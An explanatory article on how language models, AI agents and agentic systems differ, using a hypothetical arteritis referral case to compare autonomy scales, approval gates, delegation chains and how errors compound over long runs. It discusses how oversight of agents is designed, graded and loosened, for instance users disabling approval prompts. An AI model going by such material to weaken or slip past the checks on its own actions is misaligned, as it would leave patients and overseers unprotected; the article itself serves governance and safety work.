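# Language models, AI agents and agentic systems: how they are classified and what oversight each needs

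## What separates a language model, an agent and an agentic system

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Used alone, an LLM only answers prompts, and a person decides what to do with the answers. In an AI agent, a model chooses actions and carries them out through other software to complete a bounded task, such as booking an appointment. An agentic system receives a broad goal, sets its own subtasks and works over many steps, often through several agents.

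These differences matter for oversight because they change when a person can catch a mistake. A doctor can discard a poor draft after reading it, but a poor booking has already taken a calendar slot by the time anyone looks. Hospitals already use software that acts without review. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare AI agents, explained*, MUSC Health in Charleston, South Carolina, uses agents to complete 40% of its prior authorizations (requests for an insurer's approval before treatment) with no person involved. Each often took about half an hour by hand and now takes about a minute.

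One patient's case can illustrate the differences between a language model, an agent and an agentic system. Giant-cell arteritis is an inflammation of the arteries, typically those of the head, and it can cause sudden blindness. Doctors who suspect it often start steroids before tests have confirmed it. The usual first steps are a blood test called the erythrocyte sedimentation rate (ESR), a rough measure of inflammation, and an ultrasound of the arteries at the temples. In *From chat to act*, a viewpoint paper on AI in rheumatology, Madrid-García, Benavent and Merino-Barbancho (2025) describe a hypothetical agent that receives such a patient, retrieves the latest ESR, screens the health record for reasons not to give steroids and reserves an ultrasound slot without human intervention. They knew of no published study of a fully autonomous system at work in rheumatology. They describe only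 an agent handling this case, but a plain LLM or an agentic system could also be used for the same patient.

### How a language model produces an answer

Developers first train a model to predict text from books, web pages and dialogue, then tune it on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its output. To answer a prompt, the software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one of the likelier ones and adds it to the text. This repeats with the longer text until the software picks a token that marks the end. Many current models write out their reasoning before the answer by the same process. Sapkota, Roumeliotis and Karkee (2025), in *AI Agents vs. Agentic AI*, call such systems stateless because the model keeps nothing between requests and works only from the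 text in its context window, which limits how much it can take in at once. A chat feels continuous because the software resends the earlier turns with each new question.

A doctor pastes the referral letter and clinic notes for the patient with suspected arteritis into a chat window and asks for an assessment. The LLM drafts one, which may list the new headache, the pain on chewing and the patient's age, suggest giant-cell arteritis, and recommend an ESR and an ultrasound. If the ESR result came back that morning but nobody pasted it in, the model cannot look it up. The draft has no effect on the patient until the doctor acts on it.

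### The agent loop

An agent puts the same kind of model inside a loop. Sapkota and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's "Computer Use" project, in which Claude operates a mouse and keyboard. The system receives a goal, then decides on an action, performs it and observes the result, repeating these steps until the task is complete.

In the arteritis case, the goal might be to prepare this patient for the rapid-access clinic. A clinician types it, or the referral software supplies it when a letter arrives. The software around the model puts the goal in the model's context, along with standing instructions and a description of each tool the model may use. The model then writes a plan, which is just more text, to find the ESR, check for problems with steroids and book the scan.

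The next step is the tool call, a request by the model to outside software. The model writes the tool's name and the details the tool needs (the patient's number, the name of the test) in a fixed format that a program can read. The orchestration layer, which is the ordinary software around the model, carries out the request by turning this text into a database query or a booking. Because the model only produces text and never accesses the health record directly, a hospital can check, log or refuse the call at this point.

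The result, called the observation, is added to the context as text. The model then predicts its next output with the ESR included. Suppose the latest value is four months old. A fixed script that always takes the most recent result would use it anyway. An agent can revise its plan to request a new blood test and keep the scan unchanged. If the record shows an untreated infection, which makes steroids hazardous, the agent can add a warning for the doctor. These revisions depend on the model detecting the problem, which it may fail to do.

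The loop ends when the model writes a final message instead of another tool call, or when the software reaches a limit on steps or cost. It can also pause at an approval gate, where the system must wait for a person to approve an action. A hospital might put one before every steroid prescription. A run is the whole sequence from the start of the task to its end. A system can be an agent without approval gates or any other handover to a person. The review *Clinical AI agents* (Ardic, 2026) classes human oversight as a safeguard for clinical deployment and leaves it out of the capabilities that define an agent.

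### What tools, memory and planning each add

Tools let a model use other systems, and what they let it do there matters more than how many it has. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's digital-industry regulator, distinguishes between tools that only read from a system and tools that write to it. It also distinguishes tools by whether they work in a sealed test environment, inside the organisation or on outside services. In the arteritis case, two of the three actions only read. The third, the booking, writes, and it takes a slot that another patient might have had. Agents whose main tool is a computer with a browser can do nearly anything a person could do by clicking and typing, so a list of approved tools no longer describes what they can reach.

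Tools also supply abilities that the language model lacks. Madrid-García and colleagues note that an agent that looks for bone erosions on hand X-rays must rely on a clinically validated image model. The agent decides when to call the image model, but the accuracy of the reading depends on that model.

Retrieval-augmented generation is a borderline case. Software searches a set of documents, such as treatment guidelines, and adds the relevant passages to the prompt before the model answers. If the search always runs in the same way, the model chooses nothing, and the doctor is using an LLM with a better prompt. Once the model decides whether to search and what to search for, the system is a minimal agent that can only read. Some would not call even that an agent. *Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), written for the French data-protection authority, reports that the French research institute Inria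 distinguishes agentic AI by autonomous action, as opposed to mere access to information.

Memory lets a system use what happened earlier. Short-term memory holds the current exchange and the results so far, while long-term memory is a store that the system can consult in later runs. With long-term memory, the arteritis agent could find in March that it had booked the same patient in January and that the scan was negative. Memory does not separate the categories, however. IMDA lists it as a part of a simple LLM application, and Ardic considers it helpful to clinical agents but not essential to some of them.

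Planning lets a system choose its steps and their order, though how freely it can choose depends largely on its instructions. IMDA contrasts an agent that must follow a detailed standard procedure with one told to use its own judgement. It calls this freedom autonomy and distinguishes it from the agent's "action-space", the range of things its tools and permissions allow. A research assistant may plan as it likes but be unable to change a single record, while a booking agent may follow a script line by line but have write access to the whole hospital calendar. Graded scales of autonomy mostly measure how much a system does without a person's decision, so a system with a low grade can still have considerable power.

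### When the goal is broad and agents delegate

Now suppose the hospital tells a system to manage all referrals for suspected giant-cell arteritis. Nobody has listed the steps, so the system has to work out which letters count as suspected cases, which patients come first, what to do about missing blood results and when to stop chasing them. If there are eleven referrals and four ultrasound slots on Monday, the system sets itself the subtask of ranking the referrals, which a senior doctor or an experienced clinic manager would do in most hospitals. The run may last for days or have no natural end.

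In software of this kind, a lead agent often breaks the goal into tasks and hands them to other agents, such as one that reads records and one that deals with the calendar. The lead agent can call another agent in much the same way as it calls a tool. The rheumatology paper outlines a similar arrangement for a whole clinic, in which a "router" agent interprets the physician's requests and passes each to a specialist agent for clinical history, treatment planning, diagnostic support or scheduling. IMDA describes two alternatives to such a supervisor. Agents can work in sequence, each taking the previous one's output as its input, or they can work at the same time as a "swarm" and hand over to one another as needed.

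Splitting the work among several agents lets each have its own narrow permissions, so the one that reads records need not be able to change the calendar. Anthropic, which built a research product around a lead agent and parallel subagents, found in 2025 that the design suited tasks with many independent parts and more information than one context window could hold. It worked poorly for tasks in which all the agents must share the same context or depend heavily on each other's work. Arteritis referrals involve both kinds of work, because the eleven records can be checked separately but sharing out the four slots requires knowing about all eleven patients at once.

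Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, that delegation assigns authority and responsibility as well as work, which raises the question of who is accountable for the outcome. They distinguish fine-grained requests from coarse ones, which the receiver must interpret and break down further before starting. For example, a doctor may ask a lead agent to make sure the most urgent patients are seen first. The lead agent tells a scheduling agent to sort patients by ESR, a blood marker of inflammation, and the scheduling agent books those with the highest values first. A patient with blurred vision and a modest ESR then moves down the list, although every agent did as it was told. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "zone of indifference", from organisational theory, for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out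 without scrutiny. They warn that in long delegation chains, small mismatches of intent within this zone can pass through many agents unchecked.

Designers can limit the authority passed down the chain. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) takes the contract-law idea of delegation, the transfer of duties from one party to another, and translates it into rules that access-control software can check. A grant of authority may hold only under stated conditions or until a set time, require the approval of several parties, or extend no further than a fixed number of handovers. The scheduling agent could then be allowed to book arteritis scans this week but not to pass that authority on. The paper argues for controlling access because limiting the resources an agent can reach is easier than limiting everything it might do. Such rules would still have allowed the sorting by ESR, since every booking in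 that example was within the agent's authority.

### The dispute over the word "agentic"

The vocabulary has never been settled. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, traces "agent" in AI to a 1973 paper on the actor model, which describes programs as independent parts that respond to messages. By 1995, the computer scientists Wooldridge and Jennings were warning that "agent" might become a "noise term". Language models have added to the confusion, and "agentic", originally just the adjective for "agent", now has competing meanings of its own.

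Sapkota and colleagues reserve "agentic AI" for several specialised agents that cooperate. In their example, a smart thermostat that holds a set temperature is an AI agent, while a home in which separate agents for weather, energy prices, security and daily schedules share information and adjust to each other is agentic AI. The glossary in the rheumatology paper makes the same distinction. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, a summary of an expert report for the intergovernmental body, also does so. It describes the two terms as closely related but "not interchangeable", and adds that agentic AI works for longer periods and in less predictable surroundings.

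Others apply "agentic" to goal-directed systems in general. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* (Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn, 2026) treats agentic AI as the broad paradigm and a clinical agent as one instance of it. IMDA also allows an agentic system to consist of a single agent. Darous concludes from a survey of French and European institutions that they generally use the term for systems of several agents, but some of the definitions quoted there do not require more than one. Spain's data-protection authority refers to "one or more agents", and its British counterpart applies the term to language models integrated with other tools.

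A third group treats being an agent as a matter of degree. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) lists what makes a system more agentic instead of adding another definition: a complex environment, goals given without instructions for reaching them, and less user supervision. Bent also sets a minimum. To count as an agent, a system must have a lasting and measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals through several steps, and keep track of state between interactions. Bent then grades systems that meet this minimum on five dimensions: interaction with the environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and coherence over time. The thermostat, which Sapkota and colleagues count as an agent, would probably not meet the minimum, because Bent excludes fixed targets and purely reactive behaviour.

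Applied to the arteritis patient, the usages give different labels to identical software.

| Usage | Drafts an assessment from pasted notes | One agent fetches the ESR, screens the record and books the scan | Several agents manage all referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sapkota and colleagues | Generative AI | AI agent | Agentic AI |
| IMDA | Simple LLM application | Agentic system with one agent | Agentic system with several agents |
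| Thongprayoon and colleagues | LLM chatbot | Clinical agent, a form of agentic AI | Also agentic AI |
| Bent | Not an agent | Agent, if it keeps track of state between interactions | Agent, probably with higher grades |

The confusion causes practical problems. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) cites a user study in which people were unsure what an agent could do and what their own role was, and some misunderstood when they had to take over. A hospital that buys an "agentic" product may be getting a system described in either of the last two columns of the table.

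Breadth of goal is a better guide to oversight than the number of agents, because it reflects how many decisions the system will take that no person has seen in advance. Five agents in a fixed sequence, each with a narrow task and a person's approval at the end, leave fewer decisions to the software than one agent with a browser and an instruction to sort out the clinic. A supplier could also merge five agents into one, or split one into five, without changing what happens to any patient. Sapkota and colleagues still have a point, because some problems, such as two agents working from different versions of the same record, cannot arise with one agent. Breadth of goal has no sharp boundary, which supports those who speak of degrees. Preparing one patient is a bounded task and running the referral service is a broad goal, but preparing all of this week's patients could be classed as either.

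### One model in three deployments

All three versions of the arteritis case could run on the same model. In the chat window, the model has a text box and no tools. For the agent, the hospital's IT department adds read access to results and records, write access to the ultrasound calendar, and software that runs the loop. For the agentic system, it also adds a standing goal, long-term memory and permission to start other agents, each of which may be another copy of the model with different instructions.

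Researchers who classify real systems end up looking at how the model is deployed. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which selected 223 studies from 1,106 search records, defined an agent by the design of the system rather than the capability of the underlying model. A study qualified if its system worked in steps where earlier results shaped later ones, called tools dynamically, kept track of the task as it went, or coordinated several roles. Simply asking a general-purpose model a medical question did not qualify. Because any one of these features was enough, the 223 studies range from simple search assistants to teams of simulated specialists.

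European law draws a similar distinction between models and systems, but it does not define "AI agent". According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an agent typically contains at least a general-purpose model, and it counts as an AI system because it usually has some form of interface.

A product's name, like its underlying model, is a poor guide to its category. ChatGPT was a bare language model when OpenAI released it in November 2022. According to Darous's chronology, it gained web browsing in March 2023, memory from February 2024 and, in June 2025, support for a common protocol that connects it to other companies' applications. Its models also improved over those years, so the history does not isolate the effect of the tools, but a better model alone could not have let it send an email. A settings change can be enough to move a product from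 one category to the next. If an administrator gives the hospital's chat assistant write access to the ultrasound calendar, the software that previously drafted assessments can also book scans.

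## How autonomy is graded

An autonomy level grades how much a system does without a person deciding or approving. People who decide on oversight often add one because category names such as "AI agent" don't show this. For example, two hospitals might run the same arteritis agent with the same model and tools. In one, the agent books the ultrasound and a secretary sees the booking afterwards. In the other, it proposes a slot and waits for the secretary to confirm. Both systems are AI agents by most definitions, but only the second hospital can stop a bad booking before it takes the slot.

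Autonomy scales are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remote-controlled undersea machines. The best-known scale today, from the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), runs from 0, where the driver performs every task, to 5, where the car needs no driver in any conditions. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) lists alongside it a 2017 scale for medical robots. At level 3, a person selects the plan and oversees the robot as it works, and at level 4 the robot makes the decisions under human oversight.

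The SAE did not need to grade what a vehicle can affect, because a car can steer and brake at every level of the driving scale. Agents vary widely in what they can affect, and the scales researchers have proposed for them since 2025 differ partly in whether they also grade this.

### Profiles on four dimensions

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapt the driving scale and use autonomy as one of four dimensions for describing AI agents. Their autonomy grades run from A.0 to A.5. At A.1, the system performs a single automated task, and the principal (the person or people directing it) directly oversees everything else. At A.2, it performs a range of tasks while the principal stays ready to take over. At A.3, it does most tasks independently but still needs the principal's input for critical decisions. At A.4, it does everything in certain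 circumstances, and the principal oversees it in all others. At A.5, nobody oversees it.

The second dimension, efficacy, combines how much a system can change its environment with how consequential that environment is. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish simulated environments, mediated ones (where effects on the world pass through people) and physical ones. A system that only observes scores E.0 in any environment. Constrained impact in a simulated environment scores E.1, and each step up in impact or environment raises the score by one, up to E.5 for comprehensive control of a physical environment. The remaining dimensions are goal complexity, from a single direct goal (GC.1) to a system that generates its own goals (GC.5), and generality, from one task (G.1) to the full range of human cognitive work (G.5).

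They profile four systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
| Waymo driverless car | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |

AlphaGo and Claude with tools have the same autonomy grade, although AlphaGo can affect only a game and Claude can operate a web browser. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel link each dimension to a different part of oversight. Autonomy indicates how continuously someone must watch the system, and efficacy indicates how much harm is possible. Complex goals make it harder to check whether the system did what people wanted, and generality affects whether rules for one sector are enough. They consider A.5 undesirable unless the system's efficacy is contained, its capabilities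 are limited and it is reliably aligned with what people want.

The efficacy scale fits hospital software poorly. An agent that writes to the ultrasound calendar neither needs a human intermediary nor handles physical objects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel had the same difficulty grading Claude. They gave it E.3 because it works mainly through people but can also act more directly through other software. They describe the scores as rough guides and suggest that speed, scale or reversibility could be added.

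### What the user still does

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade agents on autonomy alone, according to the role left to the user. To show that the level is a design choice, they describe how one agent, with the same model and tools, would handle the same request at each of five levels. The request is for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

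At L1 the user is an operator, who plans the research and asks the agent for search terms or summaries. At L2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, the two divide the work, and the user can take over any part at any time. At L3 the user is a consultant. The agent does most of the work and asks the user for preferences and expert knowledge. The user can request changes but may have no way to take control. At L4 the user is an approver, and the agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. At L5 the user is an observer, who can only read the logs and switch the agent off.

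The consultant (L3) and approver (L4) levels are easy to confuse. Before writing the report, an L3 agent might ask what the user wants from it, while an L4 agent picks a bullet-pointed format and asks for confirmation. In the arteritis case, the L3 agent would ask the doctor which symptoms seem most worrying, and the L4 agent would present a finished booking with a button to accept it. As of June 2025, Feng and colleagues placed Microsoft Copilot at L1, OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator at L2 and the coding agent Devin at L4.

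They separate autonomy from capability because a developer can require a very capable agent to consult the user before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple task. They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends partly on tools. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day without supervision has low agency and high autonomy. IMDA makes a similar distinction between autonomy and action-space.

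If the level is a design choice, someone outside the company could certify it. Under their proposal, an autonomy certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", meaning evidence and argument that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. A government institute, a nonprofit or a company would then run private tests before issuing the certificate. Changing the agent's tools or environment could invalidate the certificate. If a hospital let the arteritis agent prescribe drugs, for example, the developer might have to renew the certificate even if every approval gate stayed in place.

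The proposed test for setting the level is less convincing. Evaluators first run the agent on a set of tasks without help, and if it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as L5. If it fails, a standby user offers approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration until the agent passes, and its level reflects the least involvement it needed. But an agent that never consults anyone and often fails would need a lot of help to pass, so it could receive a low autonomy level because of its poor performance. Evaluators would also examine logs of the user's involvement, which might expose such a case, but the procedure still doesn't separate autonomy from capability as fully as the argument requires.

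Feng and colleagues define the "user" as whoever makes the request, which can be another agent. A hospital scheduling agent that needs a lead agent's approval for every step could therefore have a low autonomy level even though no person sees any of its work.

### What an organisation permits

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes ExxonMobil's framework, which gives each system two separate grades. The Autonomous Capability Level (C1 to C5) describes what the system can do, and the Allowed Autonomy Level (A1 to A5) describes what the company lets it do. Zheng and colleagues compare this to employment, where a person may be able to do a task alone but still need approval first.

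A C1 system, such as an image-recognition model, returns a result when someone calls it. C2 systems reason well enough to advise, C3 systems plan and use tools to complete a defined task, and C4 systems turn a goal into a long series of steps. A C5 system could run an entire operation and adapt as it went.

On the permission side, a person at A1 does the work and calls the agent for single, bounded tasks. At A2 the agent advises and people carry out the advice. At A3 the agent carries out whole workflows under supervision, and a person must approve each action unless it is reversible or protected in some other way. At A4 people set the goal and limits beforehand but do not approve individual steps, some of which may be irreversible. At A5 people set only policies. The company's informal names for the five levels are "hands on", "instructions on", "eyes on", "mind on" and "mind off".

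Reviewers begin with capability, which limits how much permission a system can get, so a C3 system can go no higher than A3. They then ask whether the risk is acceptable, considering the possible impact, whether staff could reverse the system's actions and who would answer for mistakes. If the risk is too high, they choose a lower level. A system that is too risky even at A1 needs a redesign.

Zheng and colleagues describe two systems whose autonomy the company holds one level below their capability. The first finds gaps in drilling-sensor data, works out the cause and starts repair jobs. They rate its capability C4 but limit its autonomy to A3, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt data that other systems use. The company lets it act because staff can check its results against the original data and reverse the repairs. The second system answers engineers' questions about oil-field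 operations, drawing on some 20,000 field reports a year. They rate its capability C3 but allow it only to advise (A2), because its conclusions are hard to verify independently and a mistake in sizing equipment is hard to undo once the equipment is in the well. Zheng and colleagues leave a broader evaluation to future work, so these cases illustrate the method but don't show that it prevents harm.

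### Where the scales disagree

The OECD grades autonomy only in action, using four levels that Lassiter and Bent set out. A system can recommend actions but not take them, act only after a person approves (human in the loop), act unless a person steps in (human on the loop), or act with no human involvement. The table shows roughly where three arteritis systems fall on this scale and the others.

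| Scale | Chat model drafts an assessment | Agent books scans itself but waits for approval before ordering steroids | System runs the referral service and passes exceptions to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, autonomy only | A.2, like ChatGPT-3.5 | A.3 | A.4 |
| Feng and colleagues | L1 | L4 | L4 |
| Zheng and colleagues, permission | A2 | A3, if staff watch and can cancel bookings | A4 |
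| OECD | Recommends only | On the loop for scans, in the loop for steroids | On the loop |

The booking agent is in the middle of one scale and one level below the top of another because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade how much of the work the system does alone, while Feng and colleagues grade what causes the user to get involved again. The labels are also easy to confuse, since A.3 and A3 belong to different scales. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 commercial agents, treats Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.3 as equivalent to L2. But a system at A.3 does most tasks alone and needs input only for critical decisions, which fits L3 or L4 at least as well.

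The same behaviour can raise an agent's level on one scale and lower it on another. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that could send email, manage files and run commands on a computer, but places them at L2 on Mirsky's six-level scale because they could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence. An agent reaches Mirsky's L3 by recognising this and handing over to a person, but handing over more often would tend to lower its level on the scale of user roles. A hospital comparing two "L2" products could therefore be comparing an agent that cannot reliably tell when to hand over, graded on Mirsky's scale, with one that works closely with its user, graded on the scale of user roles.

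*AI Agents in Modern Healthcare* (2025) sorts clinical systems into four tiers called Foundation, Assistant, Partner and Pioneer. Foundation, the lowest, includes chatbots that schedule appointments, and Assistant includes software that warns of sepsis. Pioneer is for systems that look for treatments beyond existing guidelines. The tiers follow the sophistication of the clinical reasoning more closely than the power to act. A scheduling chatbot may make a booking, for example, while the sepsis software in the tier above only alerts a clinician. The tiers are therefore a weak guide to which actions a person needs to approve.

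### Reading the level from an agent's code

Cihon and colleagues grade agents by reading the orchestration code around the model, to avoid the cost and danger of running the agents. In a pilot, they scored applications built with AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for agents, as lower, middle or higher on each of five attributes.

Two of the attributes concern impact. An application scores lower on actions if its agents only converse, in the middle if they have preset tools, and higher if they can run any code. Its environment score depends on whether the software restricts the agents' access, runs them in a container (an isolated part of the computer), or leaves both the machine and the internet open to them. The other three attributes concern oversight. They cover whether exchanges between agents follow a fixed course or can continue without limit, how often the agents consult a person,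 and what a person can see of their work. A rater can find much of this by searching for particular settings, such as AutoGen's setting for human input, which can be "always", "terminate" or "never".

Three researchers scored ten applications. Eight received the higher autonomy score for actions, seven for environment, and seven for human involvement because they never consulted the user. All ten had at least some logs or a display. An average would have hidden the mix of scores for GPT-Academic, which scored higher on actions, environment and the interaction of its agents but lower on human involvement because it always consulted the user.

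Cihon and colleagues measured agreement between raters with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.64 overall and 0.65 for human involvement, but 0.47 for what people could see and only 0.30 for actions. The low agreement on actions is the most worrying, because what an agent can do largely determines the harm it can cause. Developers often add their own tools, which makes the range of actions hard to judge from the framework's settings. All these figures are rough because they come from only ten applications.

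Human involvement was also harder to score than its kappa suggests. Two of the applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG_Ollama, each had only one sub-agent that involved a person, yet the consensus scores put them at opposite ends for human involvement. Cihon and colleagues leave open whether an agent that requests approval after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that requests it after every mouse click. They suggest the answer may depend on the kind of action the person is approving.

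In the pilot, most developers kept AutoGen's default settings for human oversight, though one application, Composio, consistently overrode the default that kept code inside a container. The people who set a framework's defaults therefore influence the autonomy of many products built with it. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary check but object that it misses how users and agents interact. To inspect the code, a hospital would also need the supplier to give it access.

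### What a single number leaves out

In the table above, the agent that prepares individual patients and the system that runs the whole referral service are both L4. A manager who knew only that grade would not know that the second system has a broader goal, or which records either system could change.

Autonomy and risk can diverge widely in practice. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude scored nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents for autonomy and risk, each on a scale from 1 to 10. Automated checks of whether computer systems were running properly averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records for users averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. If oversight depended on autonomy alone, the status checks would get more of it than the retrieval of medical records. The scores are a model's judgements, useful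 mainly for comparison, and some of the calls may have been simulations.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action, whoever authorises it. A doctor's approval may prevent a wrong steroid dose, but it does not make the dose easier to reverse. The paper therefore pairs a five-level autonomy scale, adapted from Feng and colleagues, with a five-level scale of agency, meaning operational reach. Zheng and colleagues instead make reversibility part of how they grade permission. They note that staff can undo an agent's changes to stored program code but not its commands to a chemical plant, so the same approval rules could justify different levels. Separate scales make it easier to see whether a supplier has changed the approvals an agent needs or its operational reach.

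Feng and colleagues largely concede the point about risk, saying that an agent that can earn money alone at L5 poses similar risks to one that can do so at L4 after a simple approval. They respond that the levels describe user involvement, and that agency should be controlled separately. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), which grades AI systems that do research, goes further and calls for reporting autonomy separately from capability, generality, scale, reliability, scientific significance and risk. The US medical device regulator's risk grid also has more than one axis.

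Each added dimension gives raters another score to disagree on, and people are tempted to average the results. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026), which has seven dimensions, acknowledges that averaging assumes equal gaps between levels and equal weight for each dimension, neither of which anyone has established. Zheng and colleagues also warn that reviewers may apply an overly complex framework inconsistently or ignore it. For most hospital purposes, a single level and a list of what the agent can change, noting which changes staff can undo, would probably be more useful than a finer scale.

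### Levels that shift with the task and the user

Few products stay at one level. Staufer and colleagues, working from public documents without testing the products, graded ChatGPT Agent at L2 to L4. People use the same chat window to ask it questions and to have it act on websites, and the researchers warn that users may not anticipate which requests have real consequences. They put Perplexity's Comet, an AI web browser, at L4 to L5. HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents, is at L1 to L3 while staff set an agent up and at L5 once events trigger it automatically. Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run without it. Even a single task can have two levels. At MUSC Health, for example, only some prior authorizations go through without a person.

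Users also change an agent's level of autonomy. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, initially requires a person to approve each action. Anthropic found that new users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and intervening when needed. The OECD calls this human-on-the-loop supervision, but it doesn't fit neatly into any of the five user roles, because an approver waits for the agent to make contact and an observer can only switch it off.

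Anthropic concludes that autonomy depends on the model, the user and the product together, so it is not a fixed property of a model or system. Anthropic's data come mostly from programming, where people can run the code to see whether it works. Anthropic leaves open whether other fields will adopt agents in the same way. In medicine, for example, checking an agent's output may take significant effort, so trust could take longer to develop.

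These findings partly support the argument that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability. The longest uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. But the developer did not set the level of autonomy alone, since users could switch off the approvals. An autonomy certificate that covered a product's default settings would therefore be unreliable if users could change them.

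Because a system's autonomy level can shift, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend reappraising each deployment regularly. Zheng and colleagues leave the level to the organisation that runs the system, which can move it from A2 to A3 and back without reassessing its capability. This works only if the organisation controls the settings. A hospital's IT department can lock the approval gates, for example, but if clinicians can turn them off, it is safer to plan oversight for the highest level the software allows.

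## How errors change when a model can act

Approval gates and other checks matter most when the model has made a mistake. Suppose the four-month-old ESR in the arteritis case is normal, and the model mistakes it for a current result. An LLM, an agent and an agentic system can all make this mistake, but the consequences differ.

In a chat window, the model's mistake is a sentence in a draft, such as "The ESR is normal, so arteritis is less likely." A doctor who remembers that nobody has taken blood this week may delete the sentence, but one who misses the mistake may send the patient home.

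An agent acts on the same misreading. It books a routine scan for three weeks' time instead of an urgent one and reports that the patient is ready for the clinic. The booking looks like any other, so staff would have to open the log to find that it was based on an old blood result.

In the agentic system, later agents act on the misreading. The record-reading agent reports "ESR normal" to the lead agent but leaves out the date, so none of the later agents sees it. The lead agent ranks the patient ninth of eleven, the scheduling agent gives Monday's four slots to others, and the system stores the ranking in its long-term memory. When the patient rings on Wednesday with blurred vision, the agent that takes the call finds the patient already marked as low risk.

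Writing for clinicians, Kantor (2026) argues in *Agentic artificial intelligence in medicine and biomedical research* that a chatbot's fabrication is a single output that someone can detect, while a lead agent can act on its fabrication and pass it on to other agents, documents and orders until nobody can reconstruct where it began. This overstates how detectable chatbot errors are, since a busy reader can easily miss a fluent wrong sentence. The evidence from practice is also thin. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework*, concluded that multi-step work, tools, memory and coordination between agents may amplify the spread of errors, but only 12 of the 58 sources in their systematic review dealt with strictly agentic systems.

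### The arithmetic of a long run

Suppose a run has n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and a single error makes the whole run fail. The run then succeeds with probability pⁿ. With 20 steps and 99% reliability per step, it succeeds about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). At 95% per step, it succeeds about 36% of the time.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to find how long a run can be before its chance of success drops to a half. This gives ln(0.5)/ln(p), or about 14 steps at 95% reliability per step, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show in a test of single answers, but it makes runs ten times as long feasible.

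The formula assumes that no error is ever corrected. In practice, a calendar may reject an impossible date, or the agent may reread the blood result and see when the laboratory reported it. If each step goes wrong at rate e, and the system repairs a share r of the errors before they do damage, the failure rate per step falls to e(1 − r). An agent that errs in 5% of steps but repairs 80% of its errors fails in 0.05 × 0.2 = 1% of steps, which restores the 82% success rate.

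| Errors per step | Share repaired | Runs of 20 steps with no uncorrected error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 82% |
| 5% | None | 36% |
| 5% | 50% | 60% |
| 5% | 80% | 82% |
| 5% | 99% | 99% |

Good correction can therefore make up for a mediocre model, but a hospital that wants 99 clean runs in 100 from this agent needs to repair 99% of the agent's errors. The formula also estimates how many runs are free of error, not how many are safe, because it counts a misspelt name in a letter and a steroid dose ten times too high as equal failures.

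### Why errors cluster

Errors in real runs depend on each other, which can greatly change how many runs succeed and how badly the others fail. Suppose three runs in four go perfectly, while in the fourth the agent misreads the referral letter at the start and then gets one step in five wrong. The average error rate over all steps is still 5%, but about 75% of runs succeed, instead of the 36% expected if errors were independent. The failed runs are much worse, with about four errors each. A hospital therefore cannot predict from a supplier's average error rate per step how many patients will be affected, or how badly.

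*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes a similar pattern. It treats the assumption that errors are independent as a useful baseline, though nobody has confirmed that it holds generally. Runs tend to either end well or go seriously off course, and researchers cannot yet reliably predict which.

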